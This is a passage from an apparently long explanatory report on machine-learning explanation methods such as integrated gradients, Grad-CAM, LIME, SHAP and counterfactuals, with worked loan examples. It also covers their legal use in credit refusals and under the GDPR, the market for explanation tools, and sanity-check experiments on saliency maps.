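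Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which for photographs is usually a plain black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i between x′ and x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline, so users can check whether they have taken enough steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of that difference.

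The user has to choose the baseline, and the choice affects the attributions. Because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the model recognises a panther by its black coat. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal, but a black image and an image of random noise both fit that description. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of conditions that each identify the method uniquely.

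Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, highlights regions instead of single pixels. The later layers of an image network contain grids of numbers called feature maps, and each map responds to a pattern such as an ear or a patch of stripes. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the label's score depends on each map, averages this over the grid to get a weight, and adds the maps together:

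weight of map k = average over the grid of the score's gradient for map k

heat map = Σ (weight of map k × map k), with negative totals set to zero

For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph. The grid can show that the "cat" score came from the corner where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show whether the ears or the stripes mattered. Setting negative totals to zero also removes any evidence against the label. The user chooses which label to explain and which layer to take the maps from, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one label's region from another's.

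### LIME

Lenders' models usually work on a list of facts about a person, and a very small model of this kind is enough to compare the remaining methods. Suppose a model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a steady income and a long credit history, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). It refuses an applicant who has neither. The reason is obvious, so each method's explanation is easy to judge.

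Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based LIME on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. (The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations".) The method has four steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which facts hold for an applicant.
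2. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of these items at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a surrogate model to the weighted results, usually a sum with at most K terms, and use its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes this total as small as possible:

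Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The black box's output is f(z), the surrogate's output is g(z), and Ω(g) is a penalty that rules out surrogates with more than K terms. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user sets σ, the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The loan example has only four possible cases, so the surrogate can use all of them. The table shows one surrogate that counts the four cases equally and another that cuts a case's weight to a quarter for each step away from the applicant. (If D² is the number of facts that differ, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.85.)

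| Steady income | Long history | Model's output | Surrogate with equal weights | Weight by distance | Surrogate with those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.16 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.16 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1/16 | 0.36 |

With equal weights, the surrogate is −0.25 + ½ × income + ½ × history. The coefficient for income is ½ because a steady income raises the model's output by 1 in the half of cases with a long history and makes no difference in the others. The same reasoning applies to history. The surrogate is off by ¼ in every case, so its squared errors add up to 4 × (¼)² = ¼. The squared deviations of the model's outputs from their average of ¼ add up to 3 × (¼)² + (¾)² = ¾. The surrogate therefore explains 1 − (¼ ÷ ¾), or two thirds, of the variance.

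When weights fall with distance, the cases with a long history have a weight of 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 out of a total of 25/16, or one fifth. Both coefficients therefore drop to 0.2, and the surrogate explains only a third of the weighted variance. A narrower kernel would bring the coefficients closer to zero, because a single change never gets this applicant a loan. These differences come only from σ, since the model and the applicant stay the same.

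In this example the two facts stay equally important whatever the kernel width, but for other models the width can reverse the explanation. In an appendix to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell drew a wavy curve for a score that depends on one variable, and fitted straight lines to stretches of different lengths around the same point. Some lines sloped up and others down. They compared the problem to giving a driver directions north, which depend on how far north she wants to go. One of their lines predicted a score of −10 at a point where the actual score was 91.5.

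Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the loan example, a fit of one third should make anyone cautious. They also pointed out that the terms chosen in the first step can hide the real reason. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", an explanation in terms of patches of the image cannot convey this, because the sepia covers the whole image.

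Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that LIME does not work for loan refusals when the refused applicant is far from any approved one and a straight line poorly fits the model's behaviour between them. The applicant in the example is two steps from approval, and the distance-weighted surrogate gives 0.36 instead of 1 for the only case that would be approved.

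### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models by treating the inputs as players and the model's output as the gain, and named the result SHAP. The simplest version starts from a reference applicant and replaces her facts, one at a time, with those of the person who wants an explanation. It records how much each replacement changes the output, and then averages the changes over every possible order:

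φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for fact i and M is the number of facts. The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and v(S) is the output when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the reference. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i.

Suppose that the reference applicant has both a steady income and a long history, so the model approves her. If income is replaced first, the output falls from 1 to 0, and replacing history then changes nothing. In the other order, history causes the whole fall and income none of it. Each fact averages (−1 + 0) ÷ 2 = −½, and the two add up to −1, the full difference between the applicant and the reference. (LIME's coefficients were positive because they measured what having each fact would add, whereas these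 numbers measure what lacking it cost.)

If the reference applicant has a steady income but a short history, the model refuses her too, so there is no difference in output to divide between the features. Both women have the same history, and replacing income leaves the output at 0, so both attributions are zero. They describe the comparison correctly but give the actual applicant no reason for her refusal.

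In practice, users often compare the person with a whole group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the correct attributions are the average of those obtained by comparing her with each member separately, and that comparing her with a single average person gives the same result only for linear models. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, a quarter of the comparisons give each fact −½ and the rest give it 0, so each fact averages −⅛. The total is −¼, which equals her output of 0 minus the group's approval rate of ¼.

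Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each input. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

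LIME with its usual weights can violate the first condition. In the table, its surrogates give the refused applicant −0.25 and −0.04 instead of 0. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure compute Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. These weights are infinite for the applicant and the reference, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both.

The proof is a strong argument for SHAP over its rivals, but only for someone who accepts the three conditions and has already decided what it means for an input to be missing. Integrated gradients also come from an established formula in economics, for sharing the cost of a project, and can give a different answer. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), which compares three ways of extending the Shapley value to models, Sundararajan and colleagues took a function that returns the smaller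 of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 and 0. Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit because it is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each number ½ because the output rises only once both baseline values have been replaced. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

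People may find Shapley values natural in simple cases. In a study reported in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), researchers told 34 people that a patient's risk of a disease had risen from 20 to 80 because she had both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is evidence that the method is plausible for two factors, but it has no bearing on models with dozens of inputs.

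Such models also make the exact calculation slow. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so software often estimates the values from a sample. The same paper presented Tree SHAP, a faster version for models that combine many decision trees.

### SHAP on a scorecard

If a model adds separate points for each fact, the order of replacement does not matter. Replacing the reference applicant's income with the refused applicant's changes the total by the difference between their income points, whichever other facts have already been replaced. The attribution for income, averaged over a reference group, is therefore the refused applicant's income points minus the group's average income points. The Federal Reserve Board approved this subtraction in 1982.

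For the applicant in the earlier scorecard example, SHAP gives −25 for income, −5 for residence and −7 for credit history when the comparison group is applicants who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, the values are −20, −25 and −28. These are the same shortfalls as before, with minus signs. Lundberg and Lee give the rule for a linear model as φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on input i. Nair and colleagues derive the same subtraction for any additive model.

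SHAP therefore extends the old method to models with interactions, but it still doesn't settle which reference group to use. Income is this applicant's largest shortfall when she is compared with one group and her smallest when she is compared with the other.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference point to the lender, writing that "any reference point will work for our methodology". They describe a common practice of comparing refused applicants with someone who has the highest or nearly the highest value on every factor, but they think a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Comparing everyone with a near-perfect applicant draws attention to the factors with the most points available, even if the refused applicant could be approved without improving them. Nair and colleagues also consider using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant,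 which is the most favourable reference for the applicant. They note that this reference would differ for each applicant, which the lender might find hard to explain.

### Correlated inputs and the versions in use

The simple version of SHAP can create unlikely applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that a model's behaviour on combinations of inputs unlike its training data could distort the attributions. The alternative, called conditional Shapley values, fills in the missing facts from people who resemble the applicant on the known facts. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but several of their methods for computing it assume that the inputs are independent, which removes the difference between the two versions.

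Conditional values can credit an input that the model ignores, which is a serious drawback for legal notices. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example of a linear model that puts zero weight on one input but uses another. Because the two inputs are correlated, they get equally large conditional attributions. If a lender's model used an applicant's income but ignored her closely related postcode, the postcode could still appear among the reasons she was given. That would be hard to reconcile with the American requirement to report factors that the lender actually scored. The example also shows that SHAP matches the 1982 subtraction only if the software ignores the correlations between inputs.

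Researchers have not settled on one way to fill in missing inputs when computing Shapley values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ones: at random, conditionally on the known inputs, or by following a model of what causes what. The conditional version "has become standard", according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). It requires estimating how the inputs vary together, which is difficult, and the paper computes the conditional values with large models trained in advance to handle tables of data.

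Work on credit refusals has instead simply replaced one applicant's facts with another's, a method researchers call baseline Shapley. Nair and colleagues and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) both use it. The 2026 paper averages over reference applicants who passed, and gives one attribution to each group of related facts. It stresses that attributions which add up exactly do not prove that the lender chose an appropriate reference. A group's attribution also does not identify what to write in the notice. For example, a large value for credit cards could mean that the applicant owes a lot, has a low limit or uses too much of it.

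A lender also can't get the value for a group by adding Tree SHAP's values for the separate facts. Suppose the loan model required low debts as well, and the reference applicant met all three conditions while the refused applicant met none. Whichever fact came first in the order would cause the whole fall from 1 to 0, so each would get −⅓. If the lender treated credit history and debts as one group, that group and income would get −½ each. Adding the separate values would instead give the group −⅔, making it look twice as important as income.

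### Counterfactual explanations

In the original loan example, the applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with both a steady income and a long credit history. Neither alone would have changed the refusal. The explanation does not have to divide responsibility for the refusal between the two. It is also more useful to her than attributions of −½ and −½, from which she might conclude that fixing one would get her halfway.

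With more inputs, software has to search for the closest case x′ that gets the desired output y′. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed minimising this total:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the search raises λ until the result is close enough. The second part is the distance from the person's actual data x. They suggested measuring it by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, and adding up the results:

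d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ÷ MADᵢ

MADᵢ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for input i and the median value of that input. With this measure, a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The search also tends to alter only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance matters a great deal, as they showed with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the average. A simple squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6. Adjusting for how much each input varies gave 2.9 and 34.1. Their preferred distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9.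 All three results are true of the network, but nobody could act on the first, because 8.4 is far beyond the normal grade scale. The search also gave race meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1, until they restricted it to the two values in the data.

### The case for counterfactuals as legal explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell presented counterfactuals as a way around the dispute over the GDPR. They thought that a person who receives an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a different result next time, and that the GDPR does little for any of these aims. They argued that counterfactuals could serve all three without explaining the model's internal logic. They proposed that companies give counterfactuals to anyone who asks, even if the decision was favourable or a human took part in it.

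They argued that a short conditional sentence helps people understand a decision and suits the GDPR's demand for concise and intelligible information. They doubted that a large network's logic could be meaningfully explained to an ordinary reader, because people can keep about seven items in mind and such a network may have more than ten million adjustable numbers. A counterfactual also helps people contest a decision by narrowing the search for mistakes. The GDPR lets people correct wrong data but does not oblige a company to say which records affected the decision, so without a counterfactual, someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items.

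To help applicants get a different result, they suggested that a company could promise by contract to approve any applicant who meets the terms of her counterfactual within a set period. This would let her hold the company to its explanation, which she could not otherwise check. It would also protect her if the company replaced its model in the meantime. Companies would benefit too, they argued, because a counterfactual reveals few trade secrets and no one else's data.

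The argument is weaker on whether counterfactuals count as "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell say in one place that counterfactuals are not meant to convey that logic, and in another that they are a minimal way of informing people about it. This mattered little for their proposal, which went beyond what they thought the law required. A company that relied on counterfactuals to meet a binding duty would need a stronger argument that they qualify.

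They acknowledged other limits. The method treats inputs as independent, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will also have a shorter employment record, and the lender may refuse her again. They defended the assumption for finding errors in a file, since a mistake in one record need not come with a mistake in another. A counterfactual may also name only accurate information that the person cannot change, even though other changes would have changed the decision. They therefore recommended giving several counterfactuals, and DiCE, a later tool, generates a varied set.

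Counterfactuals are weak evidence about discrimination, because a person whose explanation leaves out race or sex cannot conclude that the model ignored it. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Those for white students did not mention race, although the same network had produced their predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought statistical analysis of many decisions was a better way to find systematic bias.

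A company that gives several counterfactuals also chooses which ones to give. Bordt and colleagues argue that whoever explains a decision after the fact usually also built the system, and can choose among many possible explanations without the recipient noticing. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with £4,000 more income, and not mention that correcting an error in her credit file would also have got her the loan.

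## The market for explanation tools, and how far the law created it

In 2024, about four in five of the British financial firms that used AI also used some method to explain it, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. Ten years earlier, researchers had published very little on the subject. Many accounts credit the law with this growth. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020), for example, describes the GDPR as directing researchers and companies towards explanation methods as a possible way to comply. The dates only partly support this view, and interviews suggest that companies used the tools mostly for purposes other than compliance.

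### Which came first

| Date | Law | Methods and research |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US Congress requires lenders to give reasons for refusals | |
| 1982 | The Federal Reserve Board approves two ways to pick reasons from a scorecard | |
| 1995 | An EU directive grants access to the "logic involved" | |
| 2004 | | First use of the abbreviation "XAI" for explainable AI |
| 2010–2014 | | Early methods for explaining single decisions, including saliency maps and estimated Shapley values |
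| 2015 | | The US military research agency DARPA plans its programme |
| February 2016 | | LIME |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR | |
| 2017 | | DARPA's programme starts; SHAP |
| May 2018 | The GDPR takes effect | |

LIME appeared two months before the EU adopted the GDPR, so the regulation is very unlikely to have prompted it. Researchers could have anticipated the regulation, which the European Commission proposed in 2012, but Goodman and Flaxman's workshop paper on the "right to explanation" came out only after LIME.

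Counterfactual explanations are the clearest exception. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed them with the GDPR in mind. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues credit the Wachter paper with introducing the method to machine learning.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA had military reasons for funding this research. Gunning presented the programme to prospective bidders in August 2016 (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). The agency expected to fund 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total.

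Bidders for DARPA's explainable AI programme could choose from two kinds of problem. In one, an intelligence analyst uses software to search huge collections of video and other data, and has to decide which of the software's recommendations are false alarms. In the other, an operator reviews how a simulated drone behaved on earlier missions and decides which future missions to give it. Eleven teams started work in May 2017. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* attributes the programme to the Defense Department's need for systems that their users can understand and manage. The department's *XAI* (2022) calls those users "future warfighters".

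Unlike a refused loan applicant, an analyst works with the same system every day, and she may discover that its explanations are misleading when a recommended lead turns out to be worthless. DARPA planned to measure whether explanations satisfied users, helped them predict the system's behaviour, improved their work and led them to trust the system when they should. It treated the ability to correct the system's errors as "extra credit", whereas the American credit law made correcting errors one of the main purposes of giving reasons.

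The programme ended in 2021. According to *Explainable AI* (2024), a paper on medical AI, the programme also made the term "XAI" popular among researchers. This complicates any attempt to measure the field by counting papers that use the term.

### What the paper counts show

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from major conferences, included five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that keywords shifted towards "explainable AI" around 2018, and noted that the GDPR took effect that year.

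Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled a larger collection of 5,199 papers from before 2023. Outside computer science, growth was fastest in 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR; 2018, when the GDPR took effect; and 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. This timing is weak evidence that the law drove the growth, because medical papers alone show the same three jumps, and computer science, which produced most of the literature, followed a different pattern.

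AI research as a whole was also growing. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading conferences and finds that output accelerated in every subfield after 2015, probably because of deep learning and the greater supply of data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, attributes the rise in explanation research mainly to the popularity of machine learning. As more people built models that were hard to understand, more people had a reason to study how to explain them. To isolate any effect of the law, we would at least need to know whether explanation research grew faster than neighbouring fields, which raw counts do not show.

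*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, found that the core papers often mention the GDPR, and concluded that the debate over the right to explanation had significantly influenced the move towards explainability. Such mentions are weak evidence that the law motivated the research, because authors who want to show that a topic matters will cite a relevant law whatever drew them to the topic.

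Citations to legal scholarship, by contrast, are weak evidence against the law's influence. In Jacovi's collection, 44 per cent of computer science papers' citations to law papers go to one article, *Accountable Algorithms*, and none of the main papers from the right-to-explanation dispute is among the ten most cited. However, the database behind the collection classifies Goodman and Flaxman's paper as mathematics, so it may have misclassified other legal papers too.

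### Toolkits, vendors and official guidance

By 2023, most of the large technology firms offered explanation software. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross et al., 2023) lists Google's tools for its cloud service, Meta's Captum, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify and Microsoft's InterpretML. Smaller firms specialised in such software, and *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark et al., 2023) evaluates products from seven of them for use in lending.

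Figures for the size of this market are poor evidence, because vendors' forecasts serve to attract customers and investors, and official estimates tend to cover much more than explanation tools. Incitti's *Show me the money (and the explanation)*, an article from a patent law firm, cites a British government estimate that 524 companies in "AI assurance" add £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Assurance includes many kinds of testing and auditing, and only 84 of those companies specialise in it.

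Regulators also helped to make the methods familiar. In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, practical guidance for organisations on explaining decisions to the people affected, which covered methods such as LIME and SHAP and their limitations. Guidance like this can turn a vague duty into demand for particular tools, even if it comes with warnings about their use.

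Sellers had commercial reasons as well. Decker and colleagues, most of whom worked at the engineering company Siemens, interviewed 36 people in industry and research. They heard that customers had become more knowledgeable about AI and that explainability helped a product stand out. The interviewers had started with the hypothesis that it would, which may have biased their findings. Some interviewees also expected regulators to require explanation methods eventually. Others thought a certifier should only test a system's performance and did not need to understand how it worked.

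### Who uses the explanations

The best evidence on how companies used explanation methods comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so were asked how their organisations used them, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Engineers were by far the most common users. They looked at which inputs mattered most to a model to find its mistakes before it went into service.

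One firm that helped lenders explain their credit models produced Shapley values for the lenders' risk analysts, who used them to check whether the models relied on the factors a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values to answer questions. Applicants did not see them, though the firm hoped to change that eventually. Organisations in the interviews held back from showing explanations to the people affected because the explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, reflected accidental patterns in the data, took too long to compute or risked revealing private information.

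The law was one of several motives. Some data scientists wanted explanations to comply with current or future rules, and one company needed to give customers reasons for its decisions on their applications. Financial firms also mentioned SR 11-7, 2011 guidance from US banking regulators on the risks of models. It encourages banks to check that their models are sound and to let independent staff challenge them. This is also legal pressure, but the explanations it calls for go to a bank's own reviewers. One research scientist said that senior managers had promoted explainability heavily, and in some organisations it had become a "checkbox".

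The sample probably leans towards organisations that took the subject seriously, since they had joined a body devoted to responsible AI. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with the data scientists who did not yet use such tools, so it had an interest in finding unmet needs. But a vendor would be unlikely to invent the main finding, that few explanations reached the public.

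A later study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), found a similar mix of motives in interviews with 15 people who worked on text-processing software. Most wanted to win users' trust, understand a model's output or fix its faults, and only one named compliance with regulations as a motive. The study does not measure how much the law matters to lenders, because the sample was small and no one was chosen for handling credit refusals.

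The Bank of England survey suggests that British financial firms, too, use explanation methods well beyond the decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which are those based "solely" on automated processing. Firms reported that only 2 per cent of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure is a rough guide, because it counts uses rather than decisions, and a single automated system may decide millions of applications. But a firm that applies Shapley values to fraud detection or its own IT operations presumably has some reason other than a customer's right to an explanation.

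### What the law plausibly caused

The main methods, LIME and SHAP, and DARPA's programme would very likely have existed without the GDPR, since engineers needed to debug their models and the military wanted its staff to know when to rely on a model. The law had a more direct effect on counterfactual explanations, and it gave researchers in many fields an easy way to justify their work. It may well have increased the number of papers, but the counts above are not enough to estimate by how much.

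The law is more likely to have created demand for these tools in American lending. The duty to explain there is specific, applies to every refusal and existed long before lenders wanted to use complex models. A lender that adopts such a model needs a way to produce the required list of reasons, so it is a natural customer for compliance tools. Even without the duty, though, the lender would have wanted to know whether its model worked.

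Better evidence would compare companies that the law affected to different degrees. *Data-Biased Innovation* made this comparison for another kind of technology. After the GDPR, companies with more exposure to the EU filed more patents for AI methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. General enthusiasm for AI cannot easily explain a difference between more and less exposed companies. The result shows that privacy law can change the direction of AI research, so it may also have affected explanation methods, even though the first ones came early.

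### How a vague duty can favour a cheap tool

Even if the law did not create the tools, it may affect which ones companies choose and how carefully they check them. Suppose a lender has to give refused applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved". It could replace its model with a scorecard, pay analysts to test the model thoroughly, or run free software that computes attributions. Each option produces a page of reasons. The applicant cannot run the model to check her page, and a regulator that asks only for documents will see a description of a respectable method. The lender would have to pay for a more accurate explanation, but nobody outside the company could see the improvement, so the free software is the obvious choice even for an honest lender.

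Companies' criteria for good explanations make the problem worse. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally used experts' judgement as the standard. The firm that worked with lenders preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results did not match human intuition. This criterion tests plausibility, and would count against a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something strange. For loan officers, the measure of quality was completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output, which exact Shapley values do by design.

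The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in employment law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights laws banned discrimination but left it unclear what compliance required. Many employers responded by creating special offices, policies and complaint procedures, which showed outsiders that they took the law seriously whether or not they treated workers more fairly. Researchers call this symbolic compliance. Edelman's later research found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance. Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing was happening in privacy law, where compliance staff and technology vendors were turning broad duties into paperwork and products.

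Explanation tools could follow this path. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) advises companies to apply at least basic explanation methods, such as feature importance, to every AI system, and presents them as a basis for audits and meeting regulatory requirements. If enough companies do so, each can cite the others as proof that it followed normal practice. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* warns that when only developers use explanations, the same people produce the evidence about a system, judge it and decide what to do about it.

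Vague duties probably do not always end this way. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), interviewed leading American privacy officers and found that unclear rules, combined with an active regulator, led companies to do more than the rules spelled out. An internal office can also give conscientious employees a position from which to demand changes. Precise rules do not prevent empty compliance either, as GMAC's letter to Terry Fischl showed.

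The interviews also only partly fit the theory. If explanations were mainly for show, companies would presumably have shown them to customers. Most instead used them internally to find faults, which is useful even when the explanations are only roughly right. The tool users Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to reflect what a model really does, and 11 of the 15 said the methods they had were not good enough for their purposes.

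## Experiments on whether explanations were true and useful

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers test explanation methods. Some tests check whether an explanation depends on the model it is supposed to describe. Several popular methods failed these tests, although critics then found faults in the tests. Other experiments check whether explanations help people make better decisions or notice a model's mistakes. On average, explanations help very little, and sometimes they make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

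### Randomising a network

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the network's answers become worthless, and an explanation of those answers should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed saliency maps for a network that labels photographs, then randomised its weights a few layers at a time, starting from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

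Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. It is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also failed.

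Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph's structure remains visible in the map. But the plus and minus signs changed. When the researchers compared the old and new maps with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

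In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. The network could only memorise the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a properly trained network. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised its shape.

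These failures were easy to miss because the maps looked right. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects in a picture without using any model, produces images that closely resemble some saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will probably find the explanation plausible, whatever the network used to choose that label.

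### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could account for the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and an accurate map would then highlight it for both. They designed tasks in which the maps for the two networks ought to differ. In one, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by only one of them, here the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods.

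Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test can also give bad maps high scores. It scores a method by how little its maps from before and after randomization resemble each other, and they proved that maps of pure random noise score extremely well. Gradient maps often resemble noise, which may be part of why they passed.

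Binder and colleagues also argued that an accurate map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank before and after the randomisation.

They developed both arguments to explain why the randomisation test conflicts with another, which blurs the regions of the photograph that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score for the label falls. On that test, Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, also did much better than those two methods.

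Binder and colleagues cite later work in which integrated gradients also passed the original test when the maps kept their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, was sensitive to the weights.

Both replies accept the principle behind the 2018 test, that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on. But on its own, the test can no longer rule a method out, and it never could show that a method is faithful.

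### Removing the important pixels

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the network does worse. But a photograph with thousands of blank pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may do worse for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by training new networks on the altered photographs, a test they called ROAR ("remove and retrain").

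The researchers tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, of birds, food and a wide range of objects. For each variant, they replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with those it rated most important, with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch and counted how many test photographs these labelled correctly. Removing the pixels that matter should cause a large drop in accuracy. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random.

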